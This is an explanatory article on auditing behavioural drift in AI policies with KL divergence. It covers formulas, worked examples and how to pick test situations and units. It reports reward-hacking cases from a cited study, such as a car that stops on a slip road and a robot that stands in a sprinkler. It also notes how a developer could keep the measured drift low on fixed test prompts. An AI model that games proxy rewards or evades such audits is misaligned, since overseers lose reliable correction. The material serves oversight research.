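# Measuring the behavioural drift of an AI policy as KL divergence from a baseline policy

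## What the measure compares and how to read it

Behavioural drift is a change in what an AI system tends to do when it meets the same situation again. For example, an office agent that used to ask permission before sending an email may ask less often some months and several updates later. Nobody can see this change in a single decision, because the system chooses with some randomness both before and after it. The change is in the probabilities of the system's possible actions. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL divergence) measures, as a single number, how far one set of probabilities is from another. Engineers have used it for more than a decade to keep AI systems near a starting point during training, and they can also use it to compare a system in service with an earlier version of itself.

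A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) writes a policy as a function that takes a situation and an action and returns a number between 0 and 1. The probabilities of all the actions in one situation form the action distribution there. For a robot, the situation is a set of sensor readings and the action is a motor command. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. The probability of a whole reply is the product of its token probabilities, and *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) uses this to treat a language model as a policy.

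The policy is the whole deployed system, which for a language model includes its prompt, tools and sampling settings. In their text-continuation experiments, for example, Ziegler and colleagues ran the pretrained model at a temperature of 0.7. They divided the model's raw scores by 0.7 before turning them into probabilities, which makes likely tokens more likely and so changes the policy without changing the weights.

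The measure compares the current policy π with a fixed reference policy π0, also called the baseline. Behavioural drift is the change from π0 to π in the probabilities of actions in the same situations. "Data drift" is a change in the situations themselves. The metrics catalogue that the OECD hosts (without vouching for its entries) lists KL divergence as a way to detect that the data a system receives in service no longer resemble its training data. Either kind of drift can occur without the other. For example, an agent can meet a completely new mix of customers while its policy stays the same.

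### What moves a deployed policy

Retraining is the obvious cause of drift because it changes the weights, but a changed prompt or tool set can shift the policy's probabilities as much with the old weights. One added line telling an agent to work independently may lower the rate at which it asks permission. A new tool adds an action that the reference policy could not take at all, which matters a good deal when calculating the divergence. A provider can also change the serving system, possibly without telling the customer, by storing the weights at lower numerical precision, replacing the software that computes the probabilities, or altering a sampling default.

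The remaining cause of drift is the lengthening context, which requires no change by anyone. As a conversation or task goes on, the model conditions on more and more of its own earlier output. This strains the definition a little, since turn ten is a different situation from turn one, but we can give the reference policy the same history and compare the two policies turn by turn. *Drift No More?* (2025) does this on a synthetic task with accumulating, conflicting constraints, using GPT-4.1 with the user's original goal and the full history as the reference. The divergence fluctuated around a level particular to each model, rather than growing without limit. This level was about 0.7 for GPT-4.1 itself and about 15 and 17.5 for two sizes of LLaMA 3.1. The LLaMA figures mostly reflect differences from GPT-4.1 that existed before the conversation began, so only the changes from turn to turn are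 relevant to drift.

### The formula, worked in both directions

For one situation s, the KL divergence of the current policy from the reference is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, \ln \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)}$$

The KL divergence is the average, over all actions, of the natural logarithm of an action's current probability divided by its reference probability, with each action weighted by its current probability. The result is in nats. Base-2 logarithms would give it in bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

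Swapping the two policies gives a different quantity. The reverse KL, KL(π‖π0), averages over the current policy's actions, while the forward KL, KL(π0‖π), averages over the reference policy's actions.

For example, in a certain situation the agent that asks permission once asked 90% of the time and went ahead without asking the other 10%. It now asks 80% of the time.

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = 0.8 \ln\tfrac{0.8}{0.9} + 0.2 \ln\tfrac{0.2}{0.1} = -0.0942 + 0.1386 = 0.0444 \text{ nats}$$

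$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = 0.9 \ln\tfrac{0.9}{0.8} + 0.1 \ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.2} = 0.1060 - 0.0693 = 0.0367 \text{ nats}$$

Each sum contains a negative term, because some action always becomes less likely when another becomes more likely. Amos (2026) notes in *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* that the total is never negative in either direction, and is zero only when the two distributions agree.

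A divergence of 0.0444 nats is usually explained as expected excess surprise, including in the OECD catalogue. The surprise of an event is minus the logarithm of the probability someone gave it. An observer who predicts today's agent with last year's probabilities therefore has, on average, 0.0444 nats of unnecessary surprise per decision. Surprise adds up over independent decisions, so after 68 of them the observer's expected log ratio reaches about 3, or odds of roughly 20 to 1 that the agent is following its new policy and not the old one. A drift of this size would be fairly plain in a week's log, though too small to see in an afternoon's spot check.

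The divergence is also not proportional to the change in behaviour. If the agent had gone from asking 90% of the time to asking 85%, the reverse KL would be 0.0122, so half the shift gives a little over a quarter of the divergence. Amos shows that near equality the first-order differences cancel, because both sets of probabilities add up to one, and only squared differences remain. Small KL values therefore make changes in behaviour look smaller than they are.

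### Where each direction grows large

The reverse KL is large when the current policy often does something that the reference policy rarely did, and the forward KL is large when the current policy has nearly stopped doing something that the reference policy often did. In the permission example both happen mildly, and the two values are close. They can differ much more when an action is rare. Suppose the agent used to delete a file in one of a million such situations and now does so in one of a hundred. The reverse KL is then 0.0822 nats and the forward KL is only 0.0100. If the frequency instead falls from one in a hundred to one in a million, the two values are swapped.

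Either the forward or the reverse KL becomes infinite when one policy takes an action to which the other gives zero probability. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on training image generators, gives the general argument. Each term in the sum is p ln(p/q), which grows without bound if p stays positive while q shrinks to zero. When p is zero, the term contributes nothing, whatever q is. So if the agent uses a new tool even once in ten thousand decisions, the reverse KL is infinite because the reference policy gave that action no probability, while the forward KL stays tiny. If someone removes a tool that the reference policy used, the forward KL becomes infinite. An infinite reverse KL correctly shows that the old policy could not have produced some of the new behaviour, but an infinite value in either direction is a poor measure of how much has changed.

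The literature usually calls the two directions "mode-covering" and "mode-seeking", labels that describe their effects in training. A policy trained to minimise the forward KL has to give probability to everything the reference does, while one trained to minimise the reverse KL may keep a few of the reference's behaviours and drop the rest. *TMPO* describes the policy as collapsing onto a single behaviour "without penalty", which is too strong, because the dropped actions contribute nothing to the reverse KL but the remaining one contributes more. If the agent asked permission every time, the reverse KL would be ln(1/0.9), about 0.105 nats, more than twice the value for the shift to 80%.

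Experiments comparing forward and reverse KL mostly test which works better as a training penalty. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports better results with reverse KL when training a small language model on mathematics, and suggests that forward KL kept the model's choices more varied than was useful for the task. In *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026), forward KL gave steadier learning curves but a lower final score. Neither result establishes which direction an auditor should use, and the better choice may depend on whether the aim is to predict lost abilities or to cap rare actions. Reporting both takes little extra work when both policies' probabilities are available.

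Amos remarks that a small KL does not bound every probability ratio, and this caution applies in both directions. An action that goes from one in a billion to one in ten thousand becomes a hundred thousand times more likely, but the reverse KL is only about 0.001 nats, a fortieth of the value for the permission example. The average is small because the action is still rare, so it is the wrong measure for an action such as wiring money to a stranger.

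### Why it is not a distance

People in the field often say "KL distance". Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models from human judgments, uses the phrase too and explains that it is colloquial. A mathematical distance has to be the same in both directions, but the KL divergence here is 0.0444 in one direction and 0.0367 in the other. A distance also has to obey the triangle inequality, which means that a direct route is never longer than a detour, and KL divergence can violate this.

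KL fails this second condition. If the agent slips further and asks only 70% of the time, the reverse KL from the 80% version to the 70% version is 0.0282 nats. The earlier step from 90% to 80% was 0.0444, so the two steps add up to 0.0726. Comparing the 70% version directly with the original gives 0.1537, more than double that sum. Anyone who compares each release only with the one before it and adds up the results will therefore understate the total drift. *Relaxed Triangle Inequality for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions* (2026) explores a weaker inequality that does hold for Gaussian distributions (the bell curves discussed below), but it can't be assumed to hold for a language model's tokens.

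### Total variation and Jensen–Shannon

Two alternatives avoid the infinities and asymmetry of KL divergence. One is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any one event. For a finite list of actions, it equals half the sum of the absolute differences, which is the form that Schulman and colleagues use. In the permission example it is 0.10, so one could run the two policies side by side, with their random choices suitably linked, and have them differ in only one decision out of ten.

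Pinsker's inequality, which *TMPO* uses for its own guarantee, bounds total variation by the square root of half the KL divergence, whether forward or reverse. A reverse KL of 0.0444 therefore means that total variation is at most 0.149; the actual value is 0.10. Total variation does not bound KL, which can be infinite even when total variation is only 0.0001.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence first forms an average policy m, halfway between π and π0, and then takes the mean of two KL divergences to it:

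$$\mathrm{JS}(\pi, \pi_0) = \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, m) + \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac12(\pi + \pi_0)$$

Because m is the average of the two policies, neither policy's probability can exceed twice that of m. Each log ratio is therefore at most ln 2, and so the whole quantity is also at most ln 2, about 0.693 nats.

The table gives all four numbers for a single action whose probability changes, with everything else the policy might do lumped together.

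| Change in the action's probability | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Jensen–Shannon | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks permission: 90% → 80% | 0.0444 | 0.0367 | 0.0100 | 0.10 |
| Common action: 50% → 51% | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.00005 | 0.01 |
| Rare action: one in a million → 1% | 0.0822 | 0.0100 | 0.0035 | 0.01 |
| New action: 0 → 1% | infinite | 0.0101 | 0.0035 | 0.01 |
| Abandoned action: 1% → 0 | 0.0101 | infinite | 0.0035 | 0.01 |

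Total variation is the same in the last four rows because each contains a one-point change, whether a coin-flip decision has shifted or the agent has begun deleting files. Jensen–Shannon divergence is finite in every row and differs between the coin-flip case and the others, but its value is almost the same whether an action was previously very rare or impossible.

Jensen–Shannon divergence's gentler treatment of rare actions matters when the divergence serves as a penalty. In *Symmetric Behavior Regularized Policy Optimization*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) set up a choice between two actions where the reference policy takes the better one only 2% of the time. The best policy takes it 6.3% of the time under a KL(π‖π0) penalty and 90.5% of the time under a Jensen–Shannon penalty. The larger change suits their purpose, which is to get a system to discover a neglected good action, but it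 would be a drawback for someone guarding against drift. A jump from 2% to 90.5% is 3.2 nats of KL(π‖π0) but only 0.48 nats of Jensen–Shannon, which is already most of that measure's range, so it can rise little further if the drift gets worse.

Jensen–Shannon divergence is still used, however. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) chose it for *DRIFT*, a training method unrelated to measuring drift despite its name, because it treats the two policies they compare symmetrically. KL remains the default partly for convenience. It is an average of log-probability differences, so it is easy to approximate from sampled outputs. Unlike the alternatives, the KL divergence of a whole reply also splits into contributions from its tokens, because logarithms turn the product of the token probabilities into a sum.

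### Continuous actions

A robot arm does not choose from a list. Its policy typically outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each joint, and the controller draws the command from the corresponding Gaussian distribution. The sum in the KL formula becomes an integral, and for Gaussians the integral has an exact solution. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives it for one action dimension:

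$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \ln\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + (\mu - \mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2} - \frac12$$

If the policy draws the command for each joint independently, the total is the sum over joints.

The formula is easier to read in the version that *FERPO* (2026) uses, with everything in units of the older policy's standard deviation. Let m be the shift in the mean in those units and r the ratio of the new variance to the old. Then

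$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \tfrac12\left(r - 1 - \ln r + m^2\right), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \tfrac12\left(\ln r + \tfrac1r - 1 + \tfrac{m^2}{r}\right)$$

The first three terms in each bracket measure the change in spread, and the last measures the change in the mean. If the spread is unchanged, shifting the mean by half a standard deviation gives a KL of 0.125 nats in either direction. If the mean is unchanged and the standard deviation halves, the reverse KL is 0.318 nats and the forward KL is 0.807; if the standard deviation doubles, the two values swap. This matches the discrete case, since a narrower policy has dropped actions and a wider one has added new ones. For Gaussians, unlike in the discrete case, a bound on the KL in one direction implies a bound in the other as long as the variances are positive, as *FERPO* shows.

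Converting joint commands from degrees to radians, or rescaling them in any other reversible way, does not change the KL divergence. This is useful but can mislead, because the divergence measures a movement relative to the policy's own noise and does not account for how close the arm is to somebody's hand. Suppose the mean of a joint command moves by 0.05 radians and the spread stays the same. If the reference policy has a standard deviation of 0.1 radians, the divergence is 0.125 nats. If the standard deviation is 0.01 radians, the same movement gives 12.5 nats.

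### Where the practice came from

Tracking this divergence began as a safeguard in reinforcement learning, where a policy improves using data that its previous version collected. If an update changes the policy a lot, the data no longer describe the situations the new policy will meet, and the estimated improvement may not be real. The remedy is to keep each new policy close to the old one. *Proximal Policy Optimization Smoothed Algorithm* (2020) credits relative entropy policy search with introducing this idea, but Schulman and colleagues list similar proposals going back to 2003, so it is less clear which came first.

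"Trust Region Policy Optimization" (TRPO) popularised limiting the KL divergence between a new policy and the old one. Its theory called for a limit in every possible situation, which is impractical to enforce, so the method limits the average over the situations that the old policy visits. The paper used this constraint to train simulated robots to swim, hop and walk, and to train other policies to play Atari games from the screen image. The field still uses the average instead of the maximum, so a policy can satisfy the limit while changing completely in a situation that seldom comes up.

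TRPO compares each policy with its predecessor, but measuring drift from a baseline requires a fixed reference. That idea came from KL control, a related line of work in which an agent seeks reward while staying close to a prior policy. *Sequence Tutor* (2016) applied KL control to models that generate sequences. It used the already trained model as the prior and trained a new model to maximise reward minus the KL divergence from that prior.

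Ziegler and colleagues applied the same penalty to language models trained on human judgments. They trained a reward model to predict people's preferences between sample texts, then trained the language model to write text that the reward model scored highly. From each score they subtracted a multiple of ln(π/π0) for that text, to stop the model from "drifting too far from the pretrained model". They did this because the reward model had been trained on texts like the original model's and might be wrong about very different ones, and because a language model trained only for high sentiment scores would end up writing incoherent text. Training runs with identical penalty settings could finish at quite different KL values, which made them hard to compare, so in some experiments they adjusted the penalty during training to reach a chosen divergence. One target was 8 nats for a continuation of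 24 tokens, about a third of a nat per token.

By 2026, most implementations of such training included a penalty of this kind, according to Lambert. Lambert also says that researchers monitor the KL value because a very large one can indicate a bug or a broken model. Developers who do this are already measuring drift during training. An audit of a deployed system measures it later, often with less access.

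### Forward, reverse and other people's labels

Sources disagree about which direction of the KL divergence is forward and which is reverse. Amos calls KL(π0‖π) forward and KL(π‖π0) reverse, where π0 is the fixed reference, and Lambert likewise writes of the "reverse KL to the reference policy". Zhu and colleagues use the opposite names in their table of divergences, where the forward KL averages over the policy under training and has the reference in second place. The first convention starts from the fixed distribution, and the second starts from whichever distribution comes first in the formula. A reader cannot tell from the word "forward" or "reverse" alone which convention a paper follows.

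A method's name doesn't reliably indicate the direction of the KL divergence either. TRPO limits KL(old‖new), whereas *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), which cites the TRPO paper for the form of the update, writes the limit as KL(new‖old). The term "policy drift" also has a narrower technical use. *CPGD* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) reserves it for the forward KL between one training step's policy and the next, and calls the comparison with a fixed reference the "reference constraint".

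Amos and Lambert's convention is more useful for measuring drift because the names depend on which policy stays fixed. Reverse KL is KL(π‖π0), an average over what the current policy does, and forward KL is KL(π0‖π), an average over what the reference policy did. A published figure should show both arguments of the KL in order. Swapping them changes the result by about a fifth in the permission example, and for an agent with one new tool, one order gives 0.01 and the other gives infinity.

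## Fixing the situations and the unit of action

The permission example had one situation and two possible actions. A deployed agent meets thousands of situations, and in each one it may write hundreds of tokens, call tools and make decisions that its owner cares about. To get a single number out of all this, an auditor has to choose a set of situations, give each a weight, and say what counts as one action:

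$$D = \sum_s d(s)\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi_0(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

Here d(s) is the weight of situation s, and the weights add up to one. The same situations and weights apply to both policies. A drift of "0.01 nats" can't be interpreted without knowing the situations and the unit of action, because changing either can multiply the figure hundreds of times while the agent stays the same. Somebody else can check a figure reported as "a reverse KL of 0.0444 nats per permission decision, averaged over 2,000 situations from the March logs".

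### Five units for one agent

Suppose the office agent handles a task in six replies of 500 tokens each, and its next-token probabilities have drifted by an average of 0.01 nats per token. Token contributions add up, so the drift is 5 nats per reply. The table gives the same drift in five units, assuming that in one of the replies the agent now asks permission 80% of the time instead of 90%.

| Unit | What counts as one action | Reverse KL in nats |
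|---|---|---|
| Token | The next word or piece of a word | 0.01 |
| Coded decision | Whether the reply asks permission or goes ahead | 0.0444 |
| Tool call | The 40 tokens that name a tool and fill in its arguments | 0.4 |
| Whole response | All 500 tokens of a reply | 5 |
| Whole episode | All six replies | 30 |

A divergence of 0.01 nats sounds negligible, but at 5 nats, a reply from the current policy is typically about 150 times as likely under that policy as under the reference policy, so one reply is usually enough to tell the two apart.

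The token is the most convenient unit because a program can sum exactly over every possible next token. But most tokens only complete a word or a stock phrase, and both policies give them probabilities near 1. Averaging over all tokens therefore hides a real change at the one token where the agent commits to sending an email. The per-token figure also depends on how the auditor averages. If one reply has 10 tokens and diverges by 1 nat in total, and another has 990 tokens and diverges by 0.99 nats, dividing total nats by total tokens gives about 0.002 nats per token. Averaging within each reply first, then across the two replies, gives about 0.05. Only the first figure gives the correct average divergence per reply when multiplied by the average reply length.

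The whole response includes everything the agent writes, which is both its strength and its weakness. A coded decision keeps only what a set of labels records, such as "asks" or "goes ahead". Since the reply determines the label, the divergence splits exactly:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{reply}) = \mathrm{KL}(\text{decision}) + \mathbb{E}_{\text{decision}\sim\pi}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\text{reply} \mid \text{decision})\big]$$

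In the example, 0.0444 of the 5 nats comes from the decision and the other 4.96 from how the agent words it. More than 99% of the response-level drift could therefore come from a change in formatting, such as more frequent bullet points. Grouping actions under labels can never increase the divergence, so the response-level figure is an upper bound for every coding scheme, though often too high to be useful. A coding scheme also misses any behaviour its author did not think to label. The labeller, whether a person or a program, has to stay the same, or a change in labelling will look like drift.

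A tool call combines a tool name from a short list with arguments that may include the whole body of an email, and the wording of that email will contribute far more to the divergence than the choice of tool. It makes sense to report the name, the recipient and any amount of money separately and leave out the free text. Token strings that differ only in spacing can also make the same call, so comparing strings can overstate the divergence between calls. If the model writes out its reasoning first, the auditor has to say whether those tokens count as part of the action.

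### Settings that belong to the policy

Sampling temperature, the system prompt and any output filters are part of the policy, so they have to be in place during the measurement. Suppose a single token determines whether the agent asks permission, and the agent asks 90% of the time at a temperature of 1. At 0.7 it asks 95.8% of the time. This is a drift of 0.024 nats with no change to the weights, more than half the size of the drift in the permission example. Temperature also changes the measured size of other drifts. When both policies are sampled at 0.7, the permission example's fall from 90% to 80% becomes a fall from 95.8% to 87.9%, and the reverse KL rises from 0.0444 to 0.054 nats.

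Each policy should run with its own system prompt. If the new prompt adds a line telling the agent to work independently, running both models with that prompt removes the change the auditor wants to measure. The situation is the input from outside the system, such as a customer's message or the contents of a file. The action is the system's output after filtering. If a model drafts forbidden replies ten times as often as before but a filter stops all of them, the deployed policy's drift is an increase in blocked replies.

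KL divergence is a poor measure of drift under greedy decoding, in which the system always takes the most probable token. Each policy gives one action a probability of 1, so the divergence in any situation is either zero or infinite. If an agent's probability of asking at a temperature of 1 falls from 90% to 80%, the greedy agent shows no drift, because it asks every time in both cases. If that probability falls from 51% to 49%, the greedy agent switches from always asking to never asking, and the divergence is infinite, although at a temperature of 1 it would be 0.0008 nats. A better measure for a greedy system is the share of situations in which the two policies choose differently, which is the total variation distance averaged over situations. The KL at a temperature of 1 is still useful as an early warning, provided it is labelled as describing the model's underlying probabilities and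 not the deployed agent's behaviour. Samplers that discard improbable tokens cause a milder form of the same problem, because a token can fall just inside the cut-off for one policy and just outside it for the other.

### From single steps to a whole episode

For an agent that works in many steps, the divergence of an episode follows from the divergences of its steps. Let an episode be a sequence of situations and actions, where each situation includes everything the policy can see, including the history. Its probability under the current policy is

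$$P_\pi = \mu(s_0) \prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

where μ is the probability of the starting situation and p is the probability of the environment's response, for example what the customer writes back. Under the reference policy only the factors π(a|s) differ. If the environment has not changed, μ and p cancel when we divide one probability by the other, and the logarithm turns the remaining product into a sum:

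$$\ln \frac{P_\pi}{P_{\pi_0}} = \sum_t \ln \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Averaging over the episodes that the current policy produces gives the chain rule:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_\pi \,\|\, P_{\pi_0}) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{s_t \sim \pi}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t) \,\|\, \pi_0(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

The episode's divergence is the sum of the expected divergences at each step, where the expectation is over the situations that the current policy reaches. For the forward KL, the expectation is over the situations that the reference policy reaches.

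A two-step example shows why measured drift depends on how often the agent reaches each decision. The agent now asks permission 80% of the time instead of 90%, which contributes 0.0444 nats. When it goes ahead without asking, it then decides whether to copy in the manager. It now does this 10% of the time instead of 50%, a divergence of 0.368 nats. Nothing else has changed. The current policy reaches the second decision in 20% of episodes, so the episode's reverse KL is 0.0444 + 0.2 × 0.368, or 0.118 nats. An auditor who tests the second decision at its rate in last year's logs, 10%, gets 0.081 nats. This understates the drift because the agent now more often reaches the decision where its behaviour has changed most.

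### Small changes in action, large changes in the states visited

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization*, argue that the divergence between action probabilities can be the wrong quantity to track. They study reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the reward its designers wrote down (the proxy) and badly on what they actually wanted (the true reward). The usual safeguard penalises the KL divergence from a safe policy's action probabilities. In their counterexample, a car is driving on a cliff road. A slightly higher chance of a sharp turn towards the edge barely changes the action probabilities, but it greatly raises the chance that the car ends up at the bottom. *Correlated Proxies*, a later revision of the paper, contains the experiments in five environments.

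They propose comparing the states that the two policies visit. A policy's occupancy measure is the share of time it spends in each state and action, with later steps counting for less:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathbf{1}\{s_t = s,\ a_t = a\}\Big]$$

The discount factor γ is just below 1, and Laidlaw and colleagues set it to 0.99 in their experiments outside language modelling. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the difference between two policies' average rewards is at most the sum of the absolute differences between their occupancy measures, which is twice the total variation distance. This bound holds for every such reward, including one that nobody has written down. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the average per-step KL gives no comparable protection by constructing an environment where a policy with an arbitrarily small average KL from the safe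 policy loses almost all the true reward, while the best policy is arbitrarily far from the safe policy.

One of their proofs uses a state that the agent leaves with a small probability at each step and never returns to. With γ at 0.99, the safe policy leaves 1% of the time and the other policy 2%, a divergence of only 0.0039 nats per decision. But the share of discounted time that the agent spends in that state falls from a half to a third.

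The chain rule helps explain this result. The divergence in this example averages 0.0013 nats per step, but over what are effectively a hundred steps, the discounted sum is 0.13. The KL divergence between the states visited is 0.056, and it can never exceed the discounted sum because the same sequence of actions determines both. Reporting the total for an episode therefore gives an auditor some protection against the cliff-road problem that a per-step average does not. The total can still be large when nothing important has changed, for instance when an agent reaches the same result by different routes.

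The experiments tested the two kinds of divergence as training penalties. In the traffic simulator, the system controls some of the cars merging onto a motorway, and the proxy is average speed. Without a penalty, a controlled car learns to stop permanently on the slip road so that the motorway traffic flows freely. In the pandemic simulator, the system sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out the political cost. In the glucose simulator, the system gives insulin to a diabetic patient, and the proxy favours saving money on insulin. In the small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes, and standing in a sprinkler makes every tomato look watered. In each case the penalty kept the system near a base policy, such as an imitation of human driving or of a standard insulin controller. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better. The traffic and glucose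 figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy, no further training | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on action probabilities | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| KL penalty on states visited | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | 7.07 |
| KL penalty on states and actions visited | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |

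The glucose results support the argument best. Penalising action probabilities prevented disaster but did not improve on the base policy, while penalising the states and actions visited closed most of the gap to −43.4, the score from training on the true reward. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the base policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. In traffic the advantage nearly disappeared. Penalising states alone did no better than penalising actions, and its five runs varied far more, with a standard deviation of 22.6 against 0.05. The chi-squared divergence, which penalises large probability ratios more heavily than KL does, often did better, but with states alone in traffic it scored −2.18, hardly above the base policy and well below the −1.29 for action probabilities.

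These comparisons have other limits. Each figure is for the best penalty strength, and finding that strength requires the true reward, which a developer would not normally have. Occupancy measures also have no simple formula in large environments, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to tell the two policies' visits apart and estimated the divergence from its output. They had to cap that output because training otherwise failed with numerical errors. A good training penalty is not necessarily a good audit measure, although the earlier version of the paper reports that divergence in occupancy predicts reward hacking much more accurately than divergence in actions.

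*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) raises a further objection. In each of several grid worlds, it compares a safe policy, a reward-hacking policy and a policy trained on the true reward. It scores each policy by its observed reward minus a penalty on occupancy divergence, and looks for a penalty strength that ranks the policy trained on the true reward above the other two. Across ten training runs per environment, there was often no such strength. A genuine improvement can take an agent as far from its old states as a hack does, so a large divergence in states shows that the agent now visits new states but not whether that is bad.

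In the fifth environment in *Correlated Proxies*, a language model learned from a reward model, and the two measures are equal. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if only one sequence of tokens leads to each text, the KL divergence between the texts visited equals the discounted sum of the per-token divergences. They expect the two measures to differ once language models hold long conversations and use tools. Whether the measures differ depends on what the auditor calls a state. If the state is the full transcript, the environment's factors cancel as before and the measures are still equal. They differ when the state is something outside the transcript, such as which files exist or how much money has left an account, because many transcripts can lead to the same state. For a tool-using agent, it is therefore worth running both policies from the same starting points and comparing how often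 each outcome occurs, as well as measuring the divergence of their actions.

### Separating changed inputs from a changed policy

Logs from two periods differ both in the situations that arose and in what the agent did in them. If d is the current distribution of situations and d0 the earlier one, the joint divergence of situations and actions splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(d\,\pi \,\|\, d_0\,\pi_0) = \mathrm{KL}(d \,\|\, d_0) + \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi_0(\cdot \mid s))\big]$$

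The term KL(d‖d0) measures data drift, and the remaining average measures behavioural drift.

A change in an agent's inputs can easily be mistaken for a change in its policy. Suppose the office agent asks permission for 95% of emails to outsiders and 45% of emails to colleagues. Last year 90% of its emails went to outsiders, so it asked 90% of the time overall. This year 70% go to outsiders, so it asks 80% of the time. An auditor who compares the overall rates will report 0.0444 nats, the same as in the permission example, although the agent's policy has not changed. The only change is in the mix of recipients, which has diverged by 0.154 nats.

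Replaying fixed inputs isolates the change in policy. The auditor saves each situation in full, including the conversation so far, the retrieved documents and the results of earlier tool calls, and presents it to both policies without carrying out the actions they choose. Both policies then face the same distribution of situations, d, so the input term is zero. A live search result or today's date in the prompt would make the inputs differ and the term nonzero again.

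Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, make a related separation for a single policy that moves from training to deployment. They measure how far its actions fall short of the best ones, and divide the change in this shortfall into a part due to the new environment and a part due to how well the learning algorithm generalises. They measure lost reward rather than KL, but their bound is relevant to replay. Its term for a change in starting situations grows in proportion to the length of the episode, while its term for a change in how the environment responds grows with the square of the length. In long tasks, the environment can therefore still affect the result considerably when only the opening message is held fixed.

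The input term can also include changes that the policy itself caused. An agent that stops asking permission will get more angry replies, and an auditor who attributes these to a change in the customers will miss a consequence of the drift. Running both policies from the same starting points in a simulator captures this effect, but replay does not.

### What pooled action counts lose

In *Memory Retrieval in Visuomotor Policies for Long-Horizon Robot Control*, Shah, Li and colleagues (2026) used such a simulator but pooled all the actions in each task. They built a robot policy that retrieves only the few most relevant items from its memory at each step, and tested whether this kept its movements closer to a human expert's. They started the robot from the same configurations as the expert demonstrations, divided each dimension of the action into bins, and counted how often the actions in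 each task fell into each combination of bins. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the robot's histogram and the expert's was 0.06 with selective retrieval and 0.07 when the policy used its whole memory. The average success rate in the simulated tasks was 31% with selective retrieval and 22% with the whole memory.

The method takes little computation and needs only a record of the policy's actions, not their probabilities. But a pooled histogram doesn't record which action was taken in which situation. In one task, the robot has to fetch an object it saw earlier on the left or right of a kitchen counter. If the object is on each side half the time, a robot that always went to the wrong side could produce nearly the same histogram as the expert and fail every time. The KL between pooled actions is never larger than the joint divergence of situations and actions, and opposite changes in different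 situations can cancel out completely. Pooling can also make a change in inputs look like drift, as in the email example.

The figure also depends on the width of the bins, and the difference between 0.06 and 0.07 is small. Shah and colleagues call the divergence a diagnostic that does not determine success, since copying the expert exactly may not be the best response when the environment varies. An auditor who must pool data should at least keep a separate histogram for each type of situation.

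### Choosing the test situations

A fixed set of test prompts gives the most comparable results over time, because every release is tested on the same prompts. It can also include dangerous situations that are too rare to appear in a sample of logs, such as a request to wire money to a new account. But the average divergence over the set does not describe ordinary use, because whoever wrote the set chose how to weight the prompts. The prompts also go out of date, and a developer who trains on them can keep the divergence low on those prompts while the agent drifts in other situations.

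Logged deployment inputs have the opposite strengths. A random sample weights each kind of situation by how often it occurs, so the result measures the drift that users encounter. The auditor should freeze the sample for as long as they want to compare results, because drawing a new one each month would mix changes in the customers into the trend. However, a frozen sample leaves out situations that have only come up since it was taken. Situations logged partway through a task also include the actions of an earlier version of the agent, and the current version might never have reached those situations. This is why the two-step example gave 0.081 nats instead of 0.118.

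To measure the divergence of whole episodes, the auditor has to let the current policy reach its own situations. The auditor runs it from saved starting points in a test environment and, at each step, computes the probability the reference policy would have given to the action. Of the three choices, only this one captures an agent gradually moving into unfamiliar situations. It also takes the most work, because the test environment needs working copies of the tools and a simulated customer who responds in the same way each time.

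The reference policy may itself be a poor standard in situations it does not normally meet. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that safe policies are often unreliable in such situations, and that one unusual action can lead to a state where the safe policy is no longer a meaningful target. If the office agent has started negotiating contracts, the old version's probabilities for the next move in a negotiation may be close to arbitrary. A large divergence at that step is then weak evidence about the quality of the move, and the earlier step at which the agent began to negotiate is more informative. The auditor can find that earlier step by keeping the divergence for each step as well as the total.

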